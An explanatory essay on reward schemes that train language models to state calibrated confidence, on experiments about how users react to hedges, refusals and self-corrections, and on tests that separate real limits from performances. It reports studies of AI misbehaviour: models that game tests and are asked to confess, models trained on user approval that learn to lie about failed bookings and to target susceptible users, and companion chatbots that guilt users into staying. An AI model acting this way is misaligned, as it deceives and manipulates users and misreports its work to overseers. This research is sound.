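Understating confidence by 0.3 lowers the expected reward exactly as much as overstating it by 0.3, so a model gains nothing from needless modesty. But stating 0.7 when the accurate confidence is 0.6 lowers the expected reward by only 0.01, while the reward for a single answer varies by more than 1 point by chance. A model therefore needs many examples to learn such fine distinctions.

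The reward also has to make the model give its best answer. If the model states its confidence honestly, it earns *p*² points on average, where *p* is the chance that its answer is right, so a likelier answer has a higher expected reward. If "Canberra" has a 60% chance of being right and "Sydney" a 30% chance, the model can expect 0.36 points for "Canberra" and 0.09 for "Sydney".

This depends on the point for being right. With the squared penalty alone, a model that answered "Canberra" and stated its confidence honestly would score −0.24 on average. It could score 0 by naming a city it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. With the point added, the deliberately wrong answer still scores 0, but the honest best answer scores 0.36 on average.

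Some other proper scoring rules are less safe to combine with a correctness point. The logarithmic rule scores a right answer as log *q* and a wrong one as log(1 − *q*), so its penalties have no limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. With natural logarithms and 1 point for being right, an honest 60% answer earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. The wrong answer scores higher on average whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for correctness lowers that threshold but never removes it.

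Because this reward depends on whether the admission is true, a rewarded admission can still be honest. But the derivation doesn't show how the model arrives at *q*. The model could earn the reward just by learning which topics it tends to get wrong, without drawing on any internal sign of doubt about the particular answer.

### Adding confidence to the reward for reasoning

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. For comparison, they trained the same base model with the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

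The researchers trained one version on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information and had reason to be unsure. They then tested it on new questions of this kind and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| | Usual reward | RLCR |
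|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training task | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Expected calibration error, training task | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, training task | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, other tasks | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Expected calibration error, other tasks | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, other tasks | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the usual reward was about as overconfident as it could be. It was wrong 37% of the time, and its calibration error of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 match what it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. The base model's calibration error on the other tasks was 0.40, so ordinary training had made calibration worse. In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I'm not sure”*, Puri says such models "become more capable and more overconfident at the same time."

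RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on its training task, though much of this came from lowering the model's confidence overall. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better). A model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would score about 0.24, so the variation in the trained model's confidence added only modest information.

On unfamiliar tasks, the RLCR-trained model's stated confidence was off by 21 points on average, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, barely fell. A user could still rank its answers by how doubtful they were about as well as before, but couldn't take "80% sure" literally. MIT EECS advertises a cut in calibration error of "up to 90 percent", which matches the result on the training task. On the other tasks, the cut was a little over half.

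A second version, trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, transferred less well to other tasks. Its AUROC on those tasks was 0.60 and its calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for the model trained with the usual reward. The researchers also tried a warm-up in which the model first imitated 500 analyses of uncertainty by a stronger model. This lowered the calibration error on other tasks to 0.18. But accuracy there fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%, so a developer who looked only at calibration would have chosen the less accurate version.

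Telling an assistant to reflect on its uncertainty is a poor substitute for training it with a reward for calibration. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the usual reward to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on the training task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

RLCR models could still give inconsistent confidence figures. If a model answers "Paris" with 90% confidence in one attempt and "Lyon" with 80% in another, and only one can be right, the figures add up to 170% when they shouldn't exceed 100%. RLCR's totals clustered around 100% on the training task but often exceeded it on unfamiliar tasks, though by less than with the usual reward.

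### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic rule but removes the incentive to answer badly. The model first writes an answer, which the training then holds fixed. It then states its confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step, and the training rewards only that step. The researchers compare this to betting, since a confident claim wins more if the answer is right and loses much more if it is wrong. They also cap the penalty, which the logarithm would otherwise make infinite for a wrong answer given with full confidence.

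Researchers trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions. Before training, the model's stated confidence was mostly 8 or more out of 10. Afterwards, its confidence ratings covered a wider range, its calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%, as it should if the training changed only the confidence ratings.

The results on other tasks were mixed. Calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions but rose slightly on common-sense questions, from 0.282 to 0.293. AUROC rose on both, from 0.51 to 0.66 and from 0.54 to 0.64. As with RLCR, the model's ability to tell better answers from worse ones transferred more reliably than the accuracy of its stated percentages.

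A probe of the model's activations was competitive with the trained model on trivia questions, with a calibration error of 0.019 and an AUROC of 0.82. But on common-sense questions, its calibration error was 0.48 and its AUROC was 0.54. The probe may have learned signs of error specific to trivia. The trained model's statements remained more accurate, which is some reason to train a model to state its own confidence instead of attaching a detector to it.

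Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested other open models, but none with more than 9 billion parameters. Calibration gains also varied, and Qwen2.5 3B still had a calibration error of 0.148 on trivia despite reaching an AUROC of 0.91. Both this method and RLCR may work better or worse on the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

### From faithful numbers to ordinary hedges

Both rewards compare confidence with an answer key. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) aim mainly for faithfulness instead in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*.

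Their model attaches a confidence score to every sentence. The training already samples several responses to each question, and the researchers estimate the model's intrinsic confidence in each sentence from the agreement among those responses. The main reward goes to scores that match this estimate. Smaller rewards go to correct answers, calibration against the answer key and the right format, partly because earlier attempts to improve faithfulness had harmed accuracy.

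The "metacognitive feedback" is an extra step in which the model predicts how faithful its own scores are. Suppose a response has ten sentences and the scores for eight of them fall close enough to the model's intrinsic confidence. Its true faithfulness is then 0.8. If the model predicts a faithfulness of *F*, the researchers calculate

*Z* = 1 − (*F* − 0.8)².

When a response is more faithful than the average of its group, the training method multiplies the learning signal for faithfulness by 1 + *Z*. A perfect prediction doubles the signal, a prediction of 0.5 multiplies it by 1.91, and a prediction of 0 multiplies it by 1.36. The model therefore earns a bonus for self-knowledge only when its response is already good, and can't earn it by accurately predicting that its scores are bad.

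A second stage turns the numbers into words. A fixed mapping matches each score to suitable hedges, and another language model works them into the text in a style that fits the user and the task. Liu and Cohan had found that when models choose their own hedges, they use different ones at similar levels of confidence. With the fixed mapping, "possibly" and "almost certainly" should reflect different levels of confidence.

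Liu and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on ten tasks. They found that faithfulness carried over to the other tasks without a loss of accuracy, and that the metacognitive step improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. Human evaluators compared the rewritten hedges with those of the strongest rival method on variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context, and preferred the rewritten hedges 96% of the time on average.

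That preference shows that the hedges read well, but it can't show that they are accurate, because an evaluator who reads "possibly" doesn't see how often the model would have repeated the claim. The rewriting stage could also bring back the problem that the first stage solved. If a company tuned the rewriter to produce whatever users liked, the wording could stop matching the scores, even if the scores stayed accurate. A developer could check for this by asking readers how confident each rewritten sentence sounds and comparing their ratings with the original scores.

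A model that faithfully reports its own confidence will still sound sure of errors it makes every time. Rewarding calibration against the answer key pushes the model to express doubt about those errors, so the method has to balance reporting the model's confidence against warning users when it is misplaced.

### A score at the end or a marker along the way

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared a final confidence score with a marker, `<uncertain>`, that the model writes during its reasoning when the current step looks unreliable. A final score comes too late to prevent a mistake halfway through the reasoning.

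The final score was 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. This is the same as the RLCR reward, since 1 − (1 − *q*)² equals 2*q* − *q*². In the first test, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score was 0.166, well below the 0.230 that a model with this accuracy would get by always stating 36%. So the model's stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the training had done more than lower its confidence on every answer.

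The reward for the marker depends on whether the answer is right and whether the marker appears.

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

Under this scoring, a model with a chance *p* of being right averages 3.5*p* points with the marker and 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 2 without it. Using the marker scores higher when 3.5*p* is greater than 7*p* − 2, so the marker should mean that the model's chance of being right is below about 57%. A developer who wanted it to flag only serious doubt could increase the penalty for using it on right answers. The model also loses points for using the marker more than twice, which discourages overuse.

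Across six sets of factual questions, training raised the share of wrong answers that came with a marker of doubt from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the model also finished with a proper answer line more often, 99.9% of the time compared with 58.9% before training. If responses without that line counted as wrong, the untrained model was right on about 30% of the responses it completed, so the training may have taught it to finish its answers without making them more accurate.

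The first marker could appear anywhere in a response, so a system could search for evidence before the model gave its answer. Guo and colleagues used each signal to decide when to search on a set of 2,500 questions. The final score triggered a search on 48.1% of questions and led to 41.6% exact answers. The marker triggered one on 61.4% and led to 40.9%. An untrained model that followed the same instructions to state its confidence reached 21.8%, and searching on every question gave 28.4%.

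The final score worked slightly better for deciding which questions needed a search, and it led to fewer searches. But the marker shows users which step is doubtful, so if it appears beside a date, they can start by checking the date. If they see only "40% sure" under a long argument, they have to look for the weak point themselves.

The marker resembles the "wait" and "hmm" of ordinary reasoning, but its reward ties it to failure. It also seems to require more learning than the final score. Training the score left the model's internal representations almost unchanged, as if the model already roughly represented its confidence and learned to report it, while training the marker substantially changed the representations in the later layers.

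Guo and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained the marker in a Qwen model, but they tested it only on factual questions. They expect programming and long tasks with tools to need richer feedback and several kinds of marker. A marker that means "I may have the wrong date" would help little if the doubt were about whether a program had deleted the right file.

### Confessions

A confidence percentage can't disclose every shortcoming. A model may be 99% sure that its code passes the tests because it wrote the code to game them. In late 2025, OpenAI described a way to train models to disclose such shortcomings through "confessions". After the model answers, it is asked for a separate report on how well the answer followed the instructions and where it fell short. The report is rewarded only for honesty, and its contents don't affect the reward for the answer.

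Scoring the answer and the report separately matters because a combined reward can favor concealment. Suppose a program that cheats earns 1 point if the grader misses the cheating and 0 if the grader learns of it, and an honest report earns 0.5. With one combined score, a model that cheats and confesses gets 0.5, while one that cheats and keeps quiet gets 1. With separate scores, the answer keeps its point whatever the report says, so confessing brings the total to 1.5 and silence leaves it at 1.

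Rewarding the confession separately doesn't make the answer itself any better. A model can be rewarded for cheating and rewarded again for admitting it. Someone has to act on the confession, for instance by rejecting the answer or warning the user. But if developers use confessions in training to penalise the answers, confessing will again reduce the model's reward.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations that encourage inventing facts, breaking instructions, cheating and acting covertly. In its confessions, the model often admitted faults that it had hidden in its answers. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, so much of the model's willingness to admit fault may come simply from being asked a separate question.

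The method could fail if the judge is wrong about whether a confession is honest. A judge who can't find the fault may give full marks to "I followed every instruction." Training then favors honesty only if telling the truth is easier for the model than inventing a clean report that passes inspection. A judge who expects to find faults could instead reward invented ones, producing a new form of rote apology. To prevent this, training has to penalize false confessions as heavily as omissions.

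A model also can't confess to an error it can't detect, such as a wrong date that it gives every time. Confessions therefore work better for shortcuts and ignored instructions, which leave traces in the model's work, than for gaps in its knowledge.

### Conversations without an answer key

The scoring-rule methods work because the trainer can tell right answers from wrong ones, but assistants also express doubt about many questions that have no answer key. A user may ask whether to leave a job, how to improve a poem or what a friend meant by a message, and the assistant may reply, "I'm not sure I'm reading this correctly." The trainer can't score that doubt and is unlikely to find out if events eventually settle the question.

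A model's judgment of difficulty is easier to score when the task has a result. A developer could apply the same squared penalty to forecasts of success like those that Barkan and colleagues collected for programming tasks. The model could then say "This is hard for me" when its estimate is low. The results from RLCR and *Rewarding Doubt* suggest that some of this skill would transfer to other kinds of task, but that the percentages would need checking in each one. They don't show whether the assistant's unprompted remarks would improve, since both studies scored a number the model was required to give.

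Rewarding faithfulness partly avoids the need for an answer key, because repeated samples show how consistently a model gives the same advice, even when no one knows whether that advice is good. But a model rewarded only for faithfulness could earn a perfect score by giving everyone the same advice and stating full confidence in it. Liu and colleagues also included rewards for accuracy and calibration, which discourage this behaviour on factual questions but require an answer key.

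Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a language model acting as a judge, or a reward model trained on human preferences, could supply the missing verdicts. The derivation shows that the model would then get the most reward by stating the chance that the judge will approve the answer, not the chance that the answer is right. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the judge accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones. The judge will accept it with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the model does best by saying "80% sure".

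If the judge is more easily persuaded by warm or fluent answers, the scoring rule would reward the model for stating more confidence in those answers, even when they are no more likely to be right. The model's confidence would be perfectly calibrated to the judge's verdicts, but it would also depend on a listener's reactions, which is what makes a limitation statement a tactic.

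## How admitted weakness affects users

An admission of weakness can work as an engagement tactic only if people respond to it in ways a company could reward, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Annotators slightly prefer answers without hedges, and Zhou and colleagues found that people usually look an answer up when the assistant sounds unsure. But people can rely on an answer less without liking the assistant less, and neither reaction shows whether they will come back.

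### Doubt and refusals

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the internet, and three of the four groups also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. One of these three groups saw replies without hedges. For the other two, a random half of the replies opened with a hedge, written in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

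| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal doubt | AI with first-person doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Person's answer was correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

Compared with no hedges, first-person doubt lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. The differences for impersonal doubt could be due to chance.

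Because the AI was right exactly half of the time, the first two rows also show roughly which answers people stopped accepting. If *A* is the share of answers that matched the AI's and *C* is the share that were correct, then

share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted = *A* − *C* + ½.

This gives 67% without hedges and 52% with first-person doubt. The corresponding share for right answers, *A* + *C* − ½, stayed at about 95% or above. These figures are approximate because the published percentages are estimates from a statistical model, but Kim and colleagues also attribute the gain to people accepting fewer wrong answers, based on an exploratory analysis.

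This is surprising, because hedges placed at random can't show which answers are wrong. They probably prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. They were also about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), so occasional doubt may have made them warier of the whole system. Even an uninformative hedge can therefore help people if the system is often wrong and they can check its answers. If the system were right 95% of the time, the same hedges would mostly waste their time.

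People were less willing to use the system when it expressed doubt in the first person, although they rated its trustworthiness about the same and didn't find it any more human. First-person wording was more engaging in the research on human speakers that Ulmer and colleagues reviewed, but Kim and colleagues' participants were more willing to use the system when its doubt was impersonal. A company that chose its wording by people's willingness to use the system would pick "It's not clear, but", which had no clear effect on accuracy.

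More detail about uncertainty doesn't always lead to more checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people similar medical questions, but showed the model's uncertainty in the interface instead of in its words. One group saw a single score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw individual words shaded by how unsure the model was. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information.

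Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Scoring the steps left agreement unchanged, but people clicked on a source for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without scores, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. No display improved accuracy. The step scores seem to have replaced outside checking, whereas first-person doubt encouraged it. But the displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers obtained the scores, so the level of detail may not explain the whole difference.

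Where the hedges appear matters more when people have no way to check for themselves. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to find and place it. Only the person can see the finished pattern, and only the AI can see all the pieces. They showed 210 people recordings of such games and asked whether they would accept the AI's move. Most participants could not see the board.

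When people couldn't see the board and received the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell them from the right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge to the messages about moves they knew were wrong. People then accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

A real assistant has no list of its wrong moves, so in another version the researchers placed the hedges where the model's own estimates showed the most uncertainty. These estimates were barely better than chance at identifying errors (AUROC of about 0.55). People deferred to the hedges without making better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues warn that hedges like these can do more harm than good. Random hedges had helped in the medical experiment because people could look up the answer, but the puzzle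 participants had little information besides the AI's messages.

Users like "I don't know" even less than a hedge. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people answers to 18 questions, some correct and others plausible but false. Four of the five groups also saw either two or four replies in which the AI said it was unable to answer. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

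On a five-point scale, false answers scored about 0.75 points below correct ones, and refusals scored roughly 1.5 points below false answers. An assistant trained on these ratings would get higher ratings for inventing an answer than for admitting ignorance, even if the answer was certain to be wrong. By contrast, the exam scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same mark.

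Giving a reason for refusals helped when they were rare. Among people who saw two refusals, satisfaction with them rose from 1.23 to 1.91 if the AI explained that it had found too little information or conflicting information. Among people who saw four, the rise was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Nahar and colleagues found that people rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused questions as no more accurate than those of one that never did. Participants had little evidence that the system answered only when it had good grounds, because the researchers rotated the refusals among the questions regardless of difficulty. Someone who used an assistant for months and found that it refused only when it would have been wrong might come to trust its answers more.

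### Mistakes that the assistant corrects

People respond better when an assistant admits a mistake and fixes it. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation. After some small talk, Drew made a false claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim.

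All three corrections were about equally effective at changing people's beliefs. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it and 4.76 when the web page did. Ratings of Drew's expertise showed a similar gap.

Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility. Their experiment can't establish this, because it had no group in which Drew made no mistake. Drew might have gained credibility by correcting itself, or it might have lost some, but less than when someone else corrected it. The experiment was also fairly small, and the reported statistics imply that the analysis covered only 102 of its participants.

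A correction like Drew's has some features of a good admission, because it identifies a specific claim that users can check. But participants drew broader conclusions from it. One thought that Drew was willing to check its own claims, and another said that the correction reinforced their trust in its information. The researchers had planted both the error and the correction, so the exchange didn't show whether Drew could find other mistakes.

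People who felt a stronger social connection with Drew changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew made the correction. This helped them here because the correction was true, but a likeable chatbot that wrongly "corrected" a true statement might also be more persuasive.

Typing errors are a clearer test of invented weakness because a chatbot doesn't type by hand. *Imperfectly Human*, by Bluvstein, Zhao and colleagues, reports experiments with 3,399 people in total. In one, 385 people had a live conversation with a scripted chatbot called Angela without knowing whether it was a person. In half the conversations, Angela made two typing errors and corrected them, for example by following "talking" with "*taking".

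The corrected errors raised ratings of how human Angela seemed from 3.27 to 3.99 out of 7. People were also more willing to recommend Angela for a reward, a week's supply of coffee (5.34 compared with 4.76). Ratings of its helpfulness, warmth and competence did not change significantly.

In another live test, with 518 people, Angela seemed more human when it corrected its errors (4.07), but uncorrected errors made it seem no more human than making none (3.50 and 3.45). In a later experiment, people watched Angela's messages appear on a screen, and those who had learned it was a chatbot still rated it as more human if it corrected a typing error (3.25 against 2.53). Across the whole experiment, people also expected an agent that corrected an error to be more helpful.

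This comes close to a pure engagement tactic, because Angela didn't have the weakness it displayed, and displaying it brought rewards without improving the service. People may also be poorly prepared for the tactic. When Bluvstein and colleagues asked 403 other people how customers would react, those people predicted that corrected typing errors would put customers off. But a typing error is trivial and has no bearing on whether an answer is reliable, so the result may not apply to an admission like "I'm not sure about this dose".

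Companies can also admit a chatbot's weaknesses before the conversation starts. Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt (2021), in *Resolving the Chatbot Disclosure Dilemma*, found that people trusted a customer-service chatbot less when they learned that it wasn't human. Telling people about the chatbot's expertise or its weaknesses could offset this loss. Because both worked, the result doesn't show that admitting weakness has any special appeal. People may simply trust a chatbot more when they know what to expect from it.

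### Delay and visible thinking

Users can infer effort from how long an answer takes. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks. Their software requested each answer immediately but held it back until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed, so the delay did not reflect how much work the answer had taken.

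People rated the answers as more thoughtful after a delay of 9 or 20 seconds (6.09 and 6.11 out of 7) than after 2 seconds (5.76). They also found them more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. The appearance of effort did not significantly change their trust in the information, and they sent about as many prompts whatever the delay.

Only some people saw the wait as a sign of effort. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% thought the AI was thinking or processing, 45% said the delay made little or no difference, and 14% suspected a technical problem.

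*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested text that claimed to show a chatbot's thinking. The researchers asked 234 people to describe a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. Before giving advice, the chatbot showed two of the three groups a "thinking" panel for five seconds. One group saw text that emphasised empathy, such as a statement that the chatbot aimed to provide a safe and supportive environment, and the other saw text that emphasised expert knowledge.

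GPT-4o wrote this text in response to a separate request to describe the chatbot's values and intentions. The text did not record how the chatbot had reached its advice. The advice came from the same instructions in all three groups, although its wording varied with each person's problem.

The empathetic text raised the chatbot's warmth rating from 4.01 to 4.71 out of 7. The text about expertise raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. Neither text significantly changed how competent the chatbot seemed or how much people wanted to talk to it again. The average wish to talk again was higher with either text (4.36 and 4.24) than without one (3.79), so a larger experiment might find an effect.

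Part of the benefit may have come from the wait. The group without a thinking panel also had no five-second pause, and people in the delay experiment thought more highly of answers that took longer. Some of Cox and colleagues' participants mentioned the time, including one who felt the chatbot had taken time to answer "mindfully". Others found the display fake or irritating, and one wanted direct answers, "not a pop psych opinion".

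Neither experiment tested how users react when an assistant shows that it is struggling. A pause or a statement of good intentions can suggest care, but "wait, hmm" might suggest either care or confusion, and "I keep failing" might put people off. Google treated Gemini's repeated self-criticism as a bug.

### How users' reactions become a model's habits

Users' reactions can shape what an assistant says if a company trains on them or uses them to choose between versions. OpenAI did both with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it relied on favourable results from a test with users. OpenAI later said that its changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The episode shows that users' approval can change a model's manner. It doesn't show that approval has produced false modesty,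 because OpenAI's account doesn't mention hedges or apologies.

In the 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on the approval of simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. In a booking task, for instance, a model learned to claim success when the booking had failed. Users don't like to hear that their booking didn't go through, so training on approval removed an honest statement of the model's limits.

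Even when just 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models also learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with most of the others. The experiments on admissions mostly report averages, which could hide this kind of targeting. If "this is hard for me too" strongly attracted a few lonely users and slightly annoyed everyone else, the average could show a small loss of appeal while an assistant learned to say it to the lonely ones.

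Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, provide more direct evidence about engagement. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps. In more than a third of their replies, the chatbots put emotional pressure on the user to stay, such as by trying to make the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, or claiming to need the user.

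In follow-up experiments, replies like these made people send more messages after they had said goodbye. They stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The replies also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. Such replies are a dark pattern made entirely of language. Designers use that term for a feature that steers people into something they wouldn't otherwise choose.

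The research on chatbots that say they need the user comes closest to showing that a display of weakness prolongs conversations. Such a chatbot presents itself as vulnerable, but it isn't admitting a limit on its knowledge or ability. These appeals prolonged conversations but also made people think worse of the product, so a company that measured only conversation length would miss the irritation and count the tactic as a success.

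None of the experiments on hedges, refusals, corrected mistakes, delays or visible thinking recorded whether people came back or had longer conversations as a result. The nearest measures are people's stated intention to use the system again, which fell when it expressed doubt in the first person, and the number of prompts they sent, which didn't change when responses were delayed. Stated intentions are a weak substitute for return visits, since people may say they would avoid a hesitant assistant and then keep using it out of habit. Companies could answer this question from their usage records.

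### Which admissions people reward

Most of the evidence that admissions protect users concerns admissions of doubt about an answer, but this kind of admission has the least commercial appeal.

Corrected typing errors and, less directly, artificial delays provide evidence that weakness can make a system likeable without making it more reliable. Drew's correction of its own mistake is a mixed case. It gave people accurate information, but it also led them to trust Drew's ability to find errors, which Drew had not demonstrated.

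These results suggest that people object less to weakness itself than to being left without an answer. A chatbot that pauses or corrects a mistake still gives users what they came for, while one that says "I don't know" leaves them with more work. If so, training on approval would favour "Sorry, I got that total wrong, and here is the right one" over "I can't work out the total from these figures", even when the second reply is the honest one. This is an inference from experiments with different tasks and rating scales, none of which compared the two kinds of admission directly.

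The same preference could distort what users learn about an assistant. Suppose it readily corrects small mistakes but seldom says it can't answer. Users who often see it admit mistakes may conclude that it would also tell them about a serious gap in its knowledge. They would then be most likely to trust it on the questions where it had learned to guess.

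## Tests that separate a real limit from a performance for the listener

When an assistant tells a lonely user "this is hard for me", users' ratings can't show whether it has reached a real limit, because people also reward a chatbot for claiming weaknesses it doesn't have. Researchers can learn more by changing one circumstance at a time and checking whether the admissions change too.

| Test | What stays the same | What changes | Result that counts for honesty |
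|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | The listener and the kind of task | How often this model fails the task | Admissions become more common as failures do |
| Listener | The task | The user's mood or expertise | Admissions separate hard tasks from easy ones equally well for everyone |
| Missing fact or tool | The question and the listener | Whether the model has what it lacked | The admission disappears once the model has it |
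| Forced attempt | The task and the listener | Whether the model may decline | Attempts fail more often where the model had declined |
| Grader | The tasks and the original model | What the model believes its grader rewards | The pattern of admissions stays the same |

### Changing the difficulty

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models logic puzzles that took from 1 to 20 steps to solve. Every puzzle had a true-or-false answer, but the models could also choose "Unknown". They chose it more often as the number of steps rose, which is some evidence of honesty. But "Unknown" could still exceed 20% of the replies on puzzles of one to three steps, so difficulty explains only some of these replies. The model's own failure rate would be a better measure of difficulty than the number of steps, which is only a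 rough guide.

An assistant could pass this test with the neutral prompts researchers usually write and still perform for other people, so the test also has to vary the listener.

### Changing the listener

In the simplest version of the test, a tester sends the same task several times, each time with a different sentence about the user, such as "I'm an accountant" or "I've had nobody to talk to all week."

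In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) had nine models describe simulated forecasts of events such as floods and cancer. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for choosing words that matched how likely the event was, but only 0.37 for describing how uncertain the forecast was, because it used moderate phrases regardless of the numbers. The researchers didn't vary the user's mood, but they cite a study that did.

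In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked four chatbots what terms such as "rare" and "common" meant for a medical risk. Anxious wording multiplied by 4.6 the odds that a chatbot would give no number, and a more severe condition multiplied them by 3.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no number for 42.8% of the anxious questions and 30.9% of all the questions. If half of the questions were anxious, as the published error margins imply, it gave no number for about 19% of the calm ones. Gemini 2.0 gave no number more than 90% of the time, whether the wording was anxious or calm.

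The chatbots could give a single number when Jackson and colleagues required one, but for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and term, that number changed significantly with the user's anxiety or the severity of the condition. These were models from early 2025, and leaving out a number isn't the same as claiming not to know it. But the result shows that a user's tone can change how much a chatbot tells them about a risk.

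Pressure from the user can have a similar effect. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) kept the evidence the same and added a message from a user who insisted on a claim. The share of questions the model declined to answer rose by 41 percentage points for gpt-oss and 21 for Qwen3.5, but barely changed for Gemma. The user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and that request may have caused some of the refusals.

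Unlike some other studies, *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) detected no change in the style of replies when users sounded frustrated. But it measured reply length and the use of phrases such as "sorry" and "I understand", so it could have missed a change in hedging.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical test, neutral users and lonely users give an assistant the same 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, and researchers count how often it says "this is hard for me".

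| | Neutral users | Lonely users |
|---|---|---|
| Remark appears on easy tasks | 5% | 30% |
| Remark appears on hard tasks | 40% | 45% |
| How many times likelier on a hard task | 8 | 1.5 |
| Chance that the task is hard, given the remark | 89% | 60% |

Before the assistant says anything, the chance that a task is hard is 50%. When the assistant admits a limit, that chance rises to 89% if the user is neutral but only to 60% if the user is lonely.

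We can measure this loss in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. With neutral users, knowing whether the remark appears removes an average of 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the difficulty. With lonely users, whom the remark may please most, it removes an average of 0.017 bits, about an eighth as much.

A researcher who tested only hard tasks would find rates of 40% and 45%, and might conclude that loneliness hardly matters. With 100 tasks in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance. On easy tasks, the rates are 5% and 30%, a difference of about five times its standard error.

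An average over all users could also hide the problem. If 2% of users were lonely, the remark would appear on 5.5% of easy tasks overall and would still be about seven times more likely on hard ones. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, models learned to target susceptible users who made up the same 2% share. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for each kind of listener.

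### Differences between listeners that are harmless

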